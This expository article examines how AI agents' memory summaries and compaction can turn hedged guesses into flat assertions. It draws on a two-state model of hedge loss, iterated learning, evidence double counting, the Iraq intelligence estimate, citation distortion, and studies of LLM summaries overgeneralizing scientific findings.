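# Loss of Hedges When AI Agents Rewrite Tentative Reasoning into Stored Notes

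## Hedges and the notes that agents keep

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search files or run programs and deciding what to do next from the results. Only stored text carries over from one session (a continuous run of the agent) to the next, so developers give agents a memory store, where the agent or its software saves text for later. Much of this text summarizes earlier work, and in later sessions the agent usually reads the summary instead of the original. Summarizing may turn a qualified guess into a firm claim, which the agent then treats as something it knows.

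In an invented example, a coding agent is trying to find out why a web service sometimes times out. The failures cluster at busy hours, so the agent suspects the connection pool, the limited set of open database connections that all requests share. It writes, "the timeouts may come from the connection pool; I have not tested this". Three sessions later, its notes contain the line "the connection pool causes the timeouts", although nobody has run a test. An agent that reads those notes has little reason to look for another cause, so it starts enlarging the pool.

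### Hedges, attributions and scope conditions

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "probably" or "not yet tested". In "The timeouts may come from the connection pool", the word "may" marks the pool as a possible cause to investigate. An attribution identifies who made a claim or where it came from, as in "The on-call engineer reported that the timeouts began after Tuesday's release." If the engineer is left out, the reader cannot ask how anyone knows this, or weigh a colleague's recollection against a log. A scope condition limits where a claim holds, as in "The timeouts occur only on the test server." Without "only on the test server", the claim also covers the live service, which perhaps nobody checked.

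These phrases, along with a claim's date and the evidence given for it, show the claim's epistemic status, which is how well supported the text presents it as being. A flat assertion is a claim stated as fact, with no hedge or attribution. The agent's first sentence about the pool had two hedges, "may" and "I have not tested this". The "I" was also a weak attribution, since it showed that the idea came from the agent and not from a log or a colleague. The later note has no hedges or attribution.

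Some hedges give very little information. If a model puts "may" in front of every claim, readers learn nothing from the word, and a summary can drop it without harm. A hedge like "I have not tested this" is more informative because it records what the agent did and did not do, which a later session cannot work out from the claim alone.

### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds. It is distinct from whether the text is true and from how confident its author is, since a doubtful author can still write an unhedged sentence. Certainty inflation is a rewrite that sounds surer than its source without new evidence to justify the change. Even if the pool is to blame for the timeouts, the later note is inflated, because the agent had no new evidence when it wrote it. If the agent had run a test in its second session and confirmed the suspicion, the firmer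 wording would have been an ordinary update. Any experiment on certainty inflation therefore has to hold the evidence fixed while the text changes.

A set of statements is calibrated if the confidence they express matches how often they are correct. For example, a forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance each is calibrated if about 70% of them happen. Suppose an agent leaves twenty untested guesses in its notes, each marked "may", and eight are correct. A reader who takes "may" to mean less than even odds will have roughly the right confidence in them. If the agent rewrites all twenty as flat assertions, the guesses are just as accurate as before, but a reader who believes them will be wrong about twelve of the twenty.

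### From reasoning to stored note

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe an agent's memory with a few functions. Simplified to one agent and a single pass, they are:

- M′ = F(M, φ)
- M″ = E(M′)
- m = R(M″, o, Q)
- a = π(o, m, Q)

The symbol φ is what the agent has just produced, which can include tool outputs, reasoning traces, partial plans and evaluations of its own work. Formation, F, extracts what looks useful and adds it to the memory M. Evolution, E, merges redundant entries, resolves conflicts between them and discards entries that seem to be of little use. Consolidation, the rewriting of conversations, records or older notes into shorter entries, happens mostly in this step. Retrieval, R, selects the memory m that suits the current observation o and the task Q, and the model, π, then chooses an action a. The last line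 doesn't include φ, so once the original text is no longer in the agent's context, a doubt can affect the action only if F, E and R have all preserved it.

The path to a stored note starts in the private reasoning that current models do at length before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, though on recent models the summary is off by default. The reasoning model never sees this summary, so the summary doesn't affect the notes it stores. Because the raw reasoning is hidden, a researcher who finds a flat assertion in Claude's notes cannot check whether a doubt came before it. Results obtained on visible text can be applied to an agent's private thinking only by inference.

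How long a model keeps its reasoning depends on the version. Recent Claude models by default keep the reasoning from earlier turns in their context (the text a model can read as it writes), while older ones lose it when the user's next message arrives. Switching models can also remove it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so when a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, the software leaves that reasoning out, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. If the coding agent had thought "not tested" but written only "looking at the connection pool next", the doubt could be lost with the reasoning, before anyone had written a summary.

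#### Compaction within a session

Long sessions fill the context before the work is done. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the session with something shorter so that the agent can continue. On Anthropic's platform, the replacement is a summary that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer's program can request the summary, or the system can produce one when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can keep the last few turns word for word. If the conversation grows long again, they can compact it again, and the new summary is then based partly on the old one.

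The default summary instruction, printed in full in Anthropic's *Compaction* as of May 2026, is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It also warns that the raw history may not be accessible afterwards, but it doesn't mention how sure the model was of what it learned. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a default prompt that covers the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve, but not certainty. Under these defaults, whether a hedge survives depends on the model. The omissions are weak evidence that hedges disappear, because a capable model might well count "not tested" as part of the current state, and developers can supply their own instructions.

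Some kinds of compaction produce no readable notes. OpenAI offers a version that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret, so nobody outside the company can count the hedges in it. Other methods delete text by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes software that clears the oldest tool results once the conversation passes a threshold, leaving a placeholder for each. Inspect has a similar mode that removes the reasoning from older turns first, then tool results. Because these rules don't rewrite anything, they can't make a sentence sound more certain, but they can leave the agent's visible remark about the pool in place after deleting the reasoning that qualified it or the log that cast doubt on it.

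The timing of summaries also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries at fixed intervals with a method in which the model checks a short list of conditions and compacts only when, for example, it has resolved a sub-task. In both methods, the model writes the summary that replaces its own trace. Over twelve fixed-interval summaries, one small model working on competition mathematics changed its answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so about 40% of these changes were for the worse. Further reasoning after each summary must account for some of the changes, and Li and colleagues did not measure hedges. One of their examples shows the opposite of inflation. A badly timed summary removed four facts that a search agent had already verified, and the agent fell back on a guess.

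#### Notes between sessions

Two widely used coding agents handle text that outlives the session differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model takes notes as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, as it stood in June 2026, describes a folder of plain text files where Claude records build commands, debugging insights and whatever else it decides would be useful in a future conversation. Each session automatically loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the other files when it judges that it needs them. The limit gives the model a reason to be brief, but a lack of space can hardly explain the omission of a hedge as short as "not tested".

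Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes its memories afterwards. OpenAI's *Memories*, the user documentation, describes a background process (off by default as of May 2026) that waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then turns it into local files. The developers' own description in the source code, OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), sets out the order of work:

1. Fixed rules choose past sessions by type, age and idle time, and filter each log down to the items that matter for memory.
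2. A model reads each filtered log and extracts a detailed memory and a compact summary.
3. Rules rank the extracted memories, first by how often Codex has used them and then by how recent they are, and drop those that have gone unused for too long.
4. A consolidation agent, for which users can set a separate model, updates the lasting memory files from the selection.

A claim can thus go through two rewrites before any later session reads it, and the second rewrite works from the output of the first. Frequently used entries also rank higher, even if no one has checked them. A wrong note about timeouts would therefore rank high in a service that keeps timing out.

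| Step | Claude Code notes | Codex memories | Claude compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to write | Model | Rules | Token threshold or developer's program |
| Choosing what to write | Model | Rules filter, then a model extracts | Model |
| Rewriting older text | Model, as it edits its files | Rules select, then a model consolidates | Model, at the next compaction |
| Bringing text back | Rule for the main file, model for the rest | Software adds memories to new sessions | Summary takes the place of older turns |

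In all three, a model chooses the words. The fixed rules decide which text gets rewritten and when, and they depend on the text's age, length and use, not on whether a sentence contains "may". In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) writes that who controls memory is perhaps the most consequential and least discussed part of its design. Besides fixed rules and models that follow a prompt, Du describes a newer kind of control in which developers train the model to store, summarise and discard.

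The path ends when an agent reads a note and acts. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, adds a check at this point. Its memories cite places in the code, and GitHub (2026) encourages the agent to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory, or to store the memory again with a new date if the citations hold up. Different Copilot agents share these memories, so the agent reading one may never have had the doubts of the agent that wrote it. The check suits claims about what the code contains. It would help less with the connection pool. The cited lines would be there and the pool would have the stated size, so the memory would get a newer date, but the check would not show whether the pool causes the timeouts.

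### Three claims to test separately

The story of the connection pool runs together three claims that could be true or false independently:

1. Writing a note removes doubt.
2. Repeated rewriting removes more.
3. The agent that reads the note acts on the firmer version.

A researcher can test whether writing a note removes doubt by comparing a statement with the first note made from it. In related work, language models' summaries overstate scientific research, and memory systems store hearsay as fact. In both cases, the doubt was someone else's and appeared in the text the model was given. An agent that records its own guess may still have the reasoning behind it in context, which could help preserve the hedge. But it may also have adopted the guess as its working plan, which could make it more likely to drop the hedge.

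Hedges might disappear gradually over repeated rewrites, or the first rewrite might remove them all and later ones copy the unhedged sentence faithfully. Du uses the term "summarization drift" for the way successive summaries discard rare details. In Du's hypothetical example, an instruction never to call the production database survives one compression but tends to vanish by the third. In the pool example, only the claim's qualification disappears, not the whole statement. That may be harder to notice, because an agent can sometimes tell that its notes lack something it needs, but "the connection pool causes the timeouts" looks complete.

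Even a note that badly overstates a claim does no damage if the agent reading it checks the claim before acting. Researchers can test whether agents do this by giving them the same claim with and without its hedge and comparing what they do. Agents may treat both versions alike. Losing the hedge does little harm if they check the claim in both cases. If they act without checking in both cases, keeping the words "I have not tested this" in the notes will not help, and a remedy would have to change how agents read them.

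## Theory: why repeated rewriting could remove doubt

Even if each rewrite of an agent's notes drops only one hedge in five, enough rewrites can remove most of them. The share that remains in the long run depends on whether later rewrites ever restore a hedge.

### A two-state model

Suppose a claim in the memory store is either hedged or flat. Each rewrite drops the hedge from a hedged claim with probability p and gives a flat claim a hedge with probability q. If hₙ is the chance that the claim has a hedge after n rewrites, then

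hₙ₊₁ = (1 − p)hₙ + q(1 − hₙ)

Gains and losses balance when the chance equals q/(p+q), and each rewrite multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − p − q. For a claim that starts with a hedge, this gives

hₙ = q/(p+q) + [p/(p+q)](1 − p − q)ⁿ

The mathematics comes from the study of language change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive the same long-run level and speed for two languages passed from learner to learner. They call a state that the chain can enter but never leave a "sink". When q is zero, the flat assertion is a sink.

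With p = 0.2 and q = 0, about 33% of hedges survive five rewrites (0.8⁵), and further rewrites eventually remove the rest. If q is 0.1 instead, about 44.5% of claims have a hedge after five rewrites, and the share levels off at one third.

The loss also slows if some hedges are easier to lose than others. A "may" inside the main verb, for example, could be more likely to survive a rewrite than a hedge added at the end of the sentence. Suppose p is 0.05 for half the claims and 0.35 for the other half, so that the average is still 0.2, and no hedge ever returns. Most of the hedges with p = 0.35 disappear early. After five rewrites, 87% of the surviving hedges have p = 0.05, and the next rewrite removes only about 9% of them all.

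| Rewrites | p = 0.2, q = 0 | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | Half p = 0.05, half p = 0.35, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Long run | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

After five rewrites, the share of claims that are still hedged is almost the same under returning hedges and mixed claims, although it eventually levels off under the first and falls to zero under the second. Measuring only that share over five rewrites therefore can't distinguish the two. That would take more rewrites, or tracking individual claims to see whether unhedged ones ever regain a hedge.

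The model doesn't account for partial losses, such as "possibly" turning into "probably". It also assumes that p is the same for every rewrite, but the first rewrite may be much more likely to remove a hedge than later ones, because it reduces a long session to a few lines, while later rewrites start from text that is already short.

The chance of a bad rewrite may also depend on what else is in the store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors, not hedges, in a store that an agent fills with its own conclusions. The stores ended up near one of two extremes instead of decaying steadily. Among the most advanced models tested, errors dominated the store by the end of 85% of runs, against a prediction of less than half. If models similarly copy the tone of the notes they read, a store of mostly unhedged notes would produce more unhedged notes, and a constant p would describe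 the process poorly.

### Why lost doubt rarely returns

An agent might write the note "the connection pool causes the timeouts" after only guessing, or after enlarging the pool and watching the timeouts stop. Once the raw record is gone, a later rewriter cannot tell from the note which happened. This is the main reason to expect a small q.

A cautious rewriter could add "may" to some unhedged notes, but without other clues it would do this to tested claims as often as to guesses. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, after five rewrites 44.5% of the guesses have a hedge, but so do 27.7% of the tested claims, a gap of 17 percentage points. With q = 0, only 33% of the guesses keep their hedge, but no tested claim gains one, so the gap is 33 points. Restoring hedges at random therefore makes the notes sound more careful but gives the reader less help in deciding what to check. To restore hedges usefully,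 the rewriter needs information from outside the sentence, such as a date that precedes the test, a link to the log, or code that contradicts the claim.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about probabilities. An agent's observations usually support several hypotheses to different degrees, but most memory systems store only the likeliest one. The agent can't recover the support for the others from that entry, so it needs new evidence, which the entry may keep it from gathering. In the paper's example, an agent gets repeated timeouts from a service called API X, stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but the agent can't learn this because it never retries.

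The connection pool is a milder case. If an agent believes the note, it will enlarge the pool, and if the timeouts continue, it has evidence against its diagnosis. Notes that lead an agent to avoid something are harder to correct, because following them doesn't test them.

### What a length limit favours

A writer short of space tends to cut words that nobody will notice are missing. Cutting "I have not tested this" from the pool note removes five words and leaves a complete sentence about the timeouts, while cutting "connection pool" removes only two and makes the note useless.

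A tight length limit, however, threatens evidence, attributions and scope conditions more than a one-word hedge like "may". A rewriter could also save space by leaving out a weak guess altogether, which removes the doubt without making any claim sound more certain. Length can't be the whole explanation, because *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) finds that expressed certainty changes over repeated paraphrases even when the output is about as long as the source.

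### Drift toward the rewriter's habits

The case for steady loss assumes that rewriters remove hedges more readily than they add them. The main result in Griffiths and Kalish gives no reason to expect that direction. In their theory of iterated learning, each learner sees only sentences produced by the learner before it. It combines them with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each language h before seeing any data. After seeing the data d, it follows Bayes' rule:

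P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a language at random according to these probabilities and produces the sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as long as the chain cannot get stuck in a subset of the languages, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke. Intuitively, this is because the prior affects every step, while the original data enter only at the first. The size of the message doesn't change where the chain converges, but according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the speed of convergence depends on how narrow the information bottleneck is.

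In an agent's notes, the hedged and flat versions of a claim correspond to the two languages, and the model's writing habits correspond to the prior. The long-run level q/(p+q) is then the share of such claims that the model hedges by habit. If it habitually hedges 80% of claims about the causes of software faults, repeated rewriting would add doubt to notes that began as flat assertions, including accurate reports of tests. A researcher can check for this by starting some chains with hedged claims and others with flat ones. Both sets will end up with the same mixture of hedged and flat claims if the notes are drifting toward a habit, whereas the flat claims will stay flat if hedges only ever disappear.

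*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure the habit itself, treating the end of a long chain as a sample from the model's prior.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling. The outcome then depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior, and a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that, given an ambiguous note, a rewriter has a 60% probability of favoring a flat assertion. It would write one 60% of the time if it sampled, but every time if it always chose the more probable option.

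It is unclear whether language models fit the theory closely enough. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that properties such as positivity and length moved toward particular values, but it did not track certainty. A working agent also differs from the learners in the theorem because it keeps making new observations. If it reruns a test between two rewrites, the result enters the notes without going through the earlier rewrites, and it can move a claim away from what the model tends to write.

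### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent can also become overconfident even if it keeps every hedge. Suppose the coding agent starts with even odds that the connection pool is at fault, then notices that the failures cluster at busy hours. If this pattern is three times as likely when the pool is at fault as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 3), the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The agent then writes "probably the connection pool".

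In the next session it reads that note, treats it as a separate finding and multiplies the odds by 3 again, which raises them to 9:1, or 90%. Another round raises them to 27:1, or about 96%. The correct probability is still 75%, because all three steps rest on one observation. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) calls this kind of error "data incest", in which people become overconfident because they treat information that comes back to them, sometimes including their own earlier ratings, as independent.

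Double counting and lost hedges need different protection. Careful wording preserves a hedge, but avoiding double counting requires knowing which notes come from the same log. Double counting could occur even if the notes stored explicit probabilities. The method that Liao and colleagues propose raises a hypothesis's probability with each supporting observation, so it would raise the probability again if the software passed in an old note as a new observation.

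The two problems can make each other worse, since an agent can mistake a note without "I suspect" for someone else's report. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, finds that agents respond to how confidently a note is phrased and not to its source. This suggests that a guess may influence agents more once it is copied without its hedge.

Telling an agent to count each source once works only when the reports from a source are exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three separate reports when their errors were independent, about 1.7 or 1.3 at intermediate levels of dependence, and one when they only repeated the source.

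When the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the exact probability. Their error grew by almost as much as the error built into the rule, so both models must have been very close to the correct answer without the instruction. The prompts gave each report's source and how dependent the reports were, information that an agent's notes rarely contain. The result therefore shows that these models can weigh related evidence properly when it is labelled, but not how they treat their own unlabelled notes.

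A note rewritten without any new observation is an exact copy in this sense. A later session that rereads the log and reaches the same conclusion adds some evidence, but less than an independent investigator would, because the same model may repeat its mistake. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in agents that grade their own answers and store the grades. The agents later retrieve wrong answers with inflated grades as if they were useful precedents, and the bias may persist even with a stronger self-evaluator. Correcting it requires evidence whose errors differ from those of the agent's own judgment.

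### Layering in the Iraq assessments

People can also lose track of uncertainty when they build on their own earlier judgments. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that parts of the estimate suffered from "layering", in which analysts based assessments mainly on previous judgments without carrying the earlier uncertainties forward.

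The committee's example concerns chemical weapons:

1. Analysts judged that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq was producing chemical agents again and held up to 500 metric tons of them, a large part of it less than a year old.

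If each of three such steps had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be 34%. The committee called building on earlier judgments a legitimate and often useful tool, but objected that readers of the estimate could not see how little direct reporting supported it.

The estimate kept some hedges in its sentence on the stockpile, which included the caveat that analysts had little specific information and used both "probably" and "possibly". But those words did not show that the judgment rested on two other uncertain judgments, so a hedge can remain in the text and still understate the doubt. The summary stated without a hedge that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and the committee concluded that the estimate had presented what analysts thought as if they knew it.

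The summary's brevity may have contributed. In PBS's *intelligence failures background report*, John McLaughlin of the CIA says it was a significant error to publish the short key judgments without sufficient caveats, and that the full text explained the uncertainties and dissents much more fully. His account fits the argument about length, although the committee faulted the whole estimate for failing to explain those uncertainties and dissents.

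Layering resembles an agent's notes because each assessment built on the previous conclusion and dropped the doubts behind it. But the analysts were drawing new inferences, while an agent that consolidates its memory may only be rewording one claim, so the Iraq case is weak evidence of how often rewording alone removes a hedge. The committee also blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, which would have pushed judgments in the same direction even if every analyst had read the original reports. The committee could reconstruct the chain because those reports still existed, but an agent cannot do this for its own conclusions if its software has deleted the log.

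### Hypotheses that became facts through citation

Scientific papers are a closer parallel to rewording, because they often restate claims from other papers. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

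Part of this belief was that the protein accumulates before other abnormalities appear, which 27 papers presented as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. One early paper had stated only that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it when stating as fact that such deposits precede another kind of damage. Greenberg calls this conversion of hypothesis into fact "citation transmutation". Of the 37 citations that supported the claim about timing, nine were to papers that contained no statement about it.

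In one case that closely resembles an agent reading its own notes, researchers overstated their own earlier work. They wrote in a paper that "our previous studies demonstrated" the order of events, but the studies they cited had either proposed that order as a hypothesis or not mentioned it.

The network also contained something like double counting. Only ten papers reported experimental data on whether the protein was abnormally present in the muscle. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to such data, and the six with unfavourable data received the rest. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. A reader who counted supporting papers would have greatly overestimated the number of independent findings, even if every paper had kept its hedges.

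*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in the literature on a type of lung surgery, so it is not unique to the muscle disease. Neither study gives a value for p. Greenberg selected one belief system and did not count how many hypotheses elsewhere in the literature remained hypotheses. Classifying a sentence as hypothesis or fact also takes judgment, and a second investigator checked the extracted text for only 17% of the papers.

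A firm claim can help a scientist publish a paper or win a grant, and an agent has no such reason to overstate. Scientists also choose which papers to cite, whereas an agent may have to work from whatever its software retrieves. Citations let a suspicious reader trace a claim back to its source, and Greenberg could compare the early "may" with the later assertion because both papers were still in print. If an agent overwrites its note and keeps no earlier version, neither the agent nor an outside auditor can make that comparison or tell that the claim was ever a guess.

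## Experiments on summaries of scientific papers

Greenberg followed one claim through papers that people wrote over many years. Because language models restate findings on request, an experimenter can collect thousands of restatements and compare each with its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) did this with 4,900 summaries by ten models. The study looked mainly for lost scope conditions. It counted a summary as overgeneralized if the summary applied a finding more widely than the source did, whether or not it also sounded more certain.

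### How the researchers coded the summaries

Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. Human experts had already summarized these articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could also compare the models' summaries with human ones.

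Coders marked a text as "generalized" if its statements of results contained at least one of the following, and as "restricted" if they contained none:

- an unquantified generalization, or generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", which leaves open how many people it covers
- a result in the present tense, which reads as a standing fact, where the past tense would report what happened in one sample
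- a recommendation, such as advising a therapy instead of reporting that patients benefited from it

Two people did the coding. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of them and largely agreed. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.)

One abstract described a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect body mass index. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the body mass index result. It also adds a claim that the drug is safe, which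 was not in the original conclusion.

A summary can broaden a claim and add a hedge at the same time. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The coders counted this as an overgeneralization because it changed the past tense to the present, even though "suggest" makes the sentence sound less certain. The study's figures therefore don't measure how often summaries lose hedges.

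### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had them, first after a plain request and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The first four models were already in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
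|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. These figures are what remains after subtracting the 20% of abstracts that were already generalized. For example, LLaMA 3.3's rate was 93% when it was asked for accuracy, which gives the 73%. Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the result as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the coders did not judge whether the broader claims were false.

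The researchers counted six of the ten models as significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalize. The other four were the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But two models on opposite sides of this division had similar results. ChatGPT-4.5 was counted among the six even though its p-value of 0.047 is above the corrected threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not counted, had almost the same share of generalized summaries and a p-value of 0.064. Its summaries were generalized twice as often as the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is hardly evidence that it kept to its sources.

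The researchers conclude that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2, and both newer Claude models generalized more often than Claude 2. OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound confident and widely applicable, but they did not test this. They also used some models through chat websites with undisclosed settings, so the models differed in more than age. Temperature, one such setting, controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

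Overall, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but call the idea untested. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope, so a summary with the phrase "is effective" could still count as accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved under the same instruction, so the effect did not hold for every model in the study.

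#### Rough values for p and q

The counts give estimates of p and q in the two-state model, with "restricted" in place of "hedged". Of the 200 abstracts, 92 had restricted conclusions and 108 had generalized ones. After a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 92 and narrowed 8 of the 108, so p is about 0.45 and q about 0.07. Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so p is about 0.11 and q about 0.12.

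If every later rewrite behaved like the first, GPT-4 Turbo would end up with about 14% of conclusions restricted, and Claude 2 with about 53%, slightly more than in the original abstracts. The study didn't test repeated summaries, and a second rewrite may well behave differently. The results still show that models sometimes restore a restriction, and that the choice of model can determine whether there is a net loss.

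### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of human summaries are generalized. Their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of the models' summaries, or 2.7 times the human share. If the human share were 50%, the models' would be 83%, or 1.7 times as high. The phrase "nearly five times as likely" in the paper's abstract would be approximately right only if generalized conclusions were rare, and they were common.

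The ratio also combines results from very different models. Against the same human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4, so a different mix of models would have given a different average. The ratio also does not measure how far a summary strayed from the paper, because one present-tense sentence counted as much as several sweeping recommendations. Longer summaries have more chances to include such a sentence, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

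Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* also left out some limits of the comparison with human experts. It reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts involved only 600 summaries and no Llama model.

### Whether broader claims mislead readers

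Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by the source's wording and did not ask whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that this makes normal interpretation look like error. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that the discussion sections of the same papers often generalize much further, and that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. On this view, the study measures how closely models keep to the text but can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

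That objection is fair, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizations can be warranted and useful. But the comparison on full articles partly answers it, because the models had whole papers to work from and still generalized more than people who summarized the same papers. Those people were experts writing for doctors, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that others, such as a university press office, might generalize more. For dulaglutide, at least, the shortening removed facts that a doctor would need.

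The harm a generic does also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. The changes counted in the earlier study therefore have a modest effect on how widely readers think a conclusion applies.

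Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower, so scientists may write generics without realizing how broadly the public will take them. But ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. The gaps were wider for past-tense claims, at about 0.45 and 0.81 points, which suggests that the past tense lowers these models' ratings less than people's. Both models also rated generics as more credible than laypeople did. Some of this may reflect the models' knowledge, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings with established findings on the same topic.

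When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium effect, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the people's. In one explanation, ChatGPT-5 wrote that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message" for non-experts. This hints that some models drop qualifications because they are writing for a general audience. If so, a different audience might change the result.

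### Evidence from 2026 models

No one appears to have repeated the original study on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalizations. He calls this anecdotal, and one article is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

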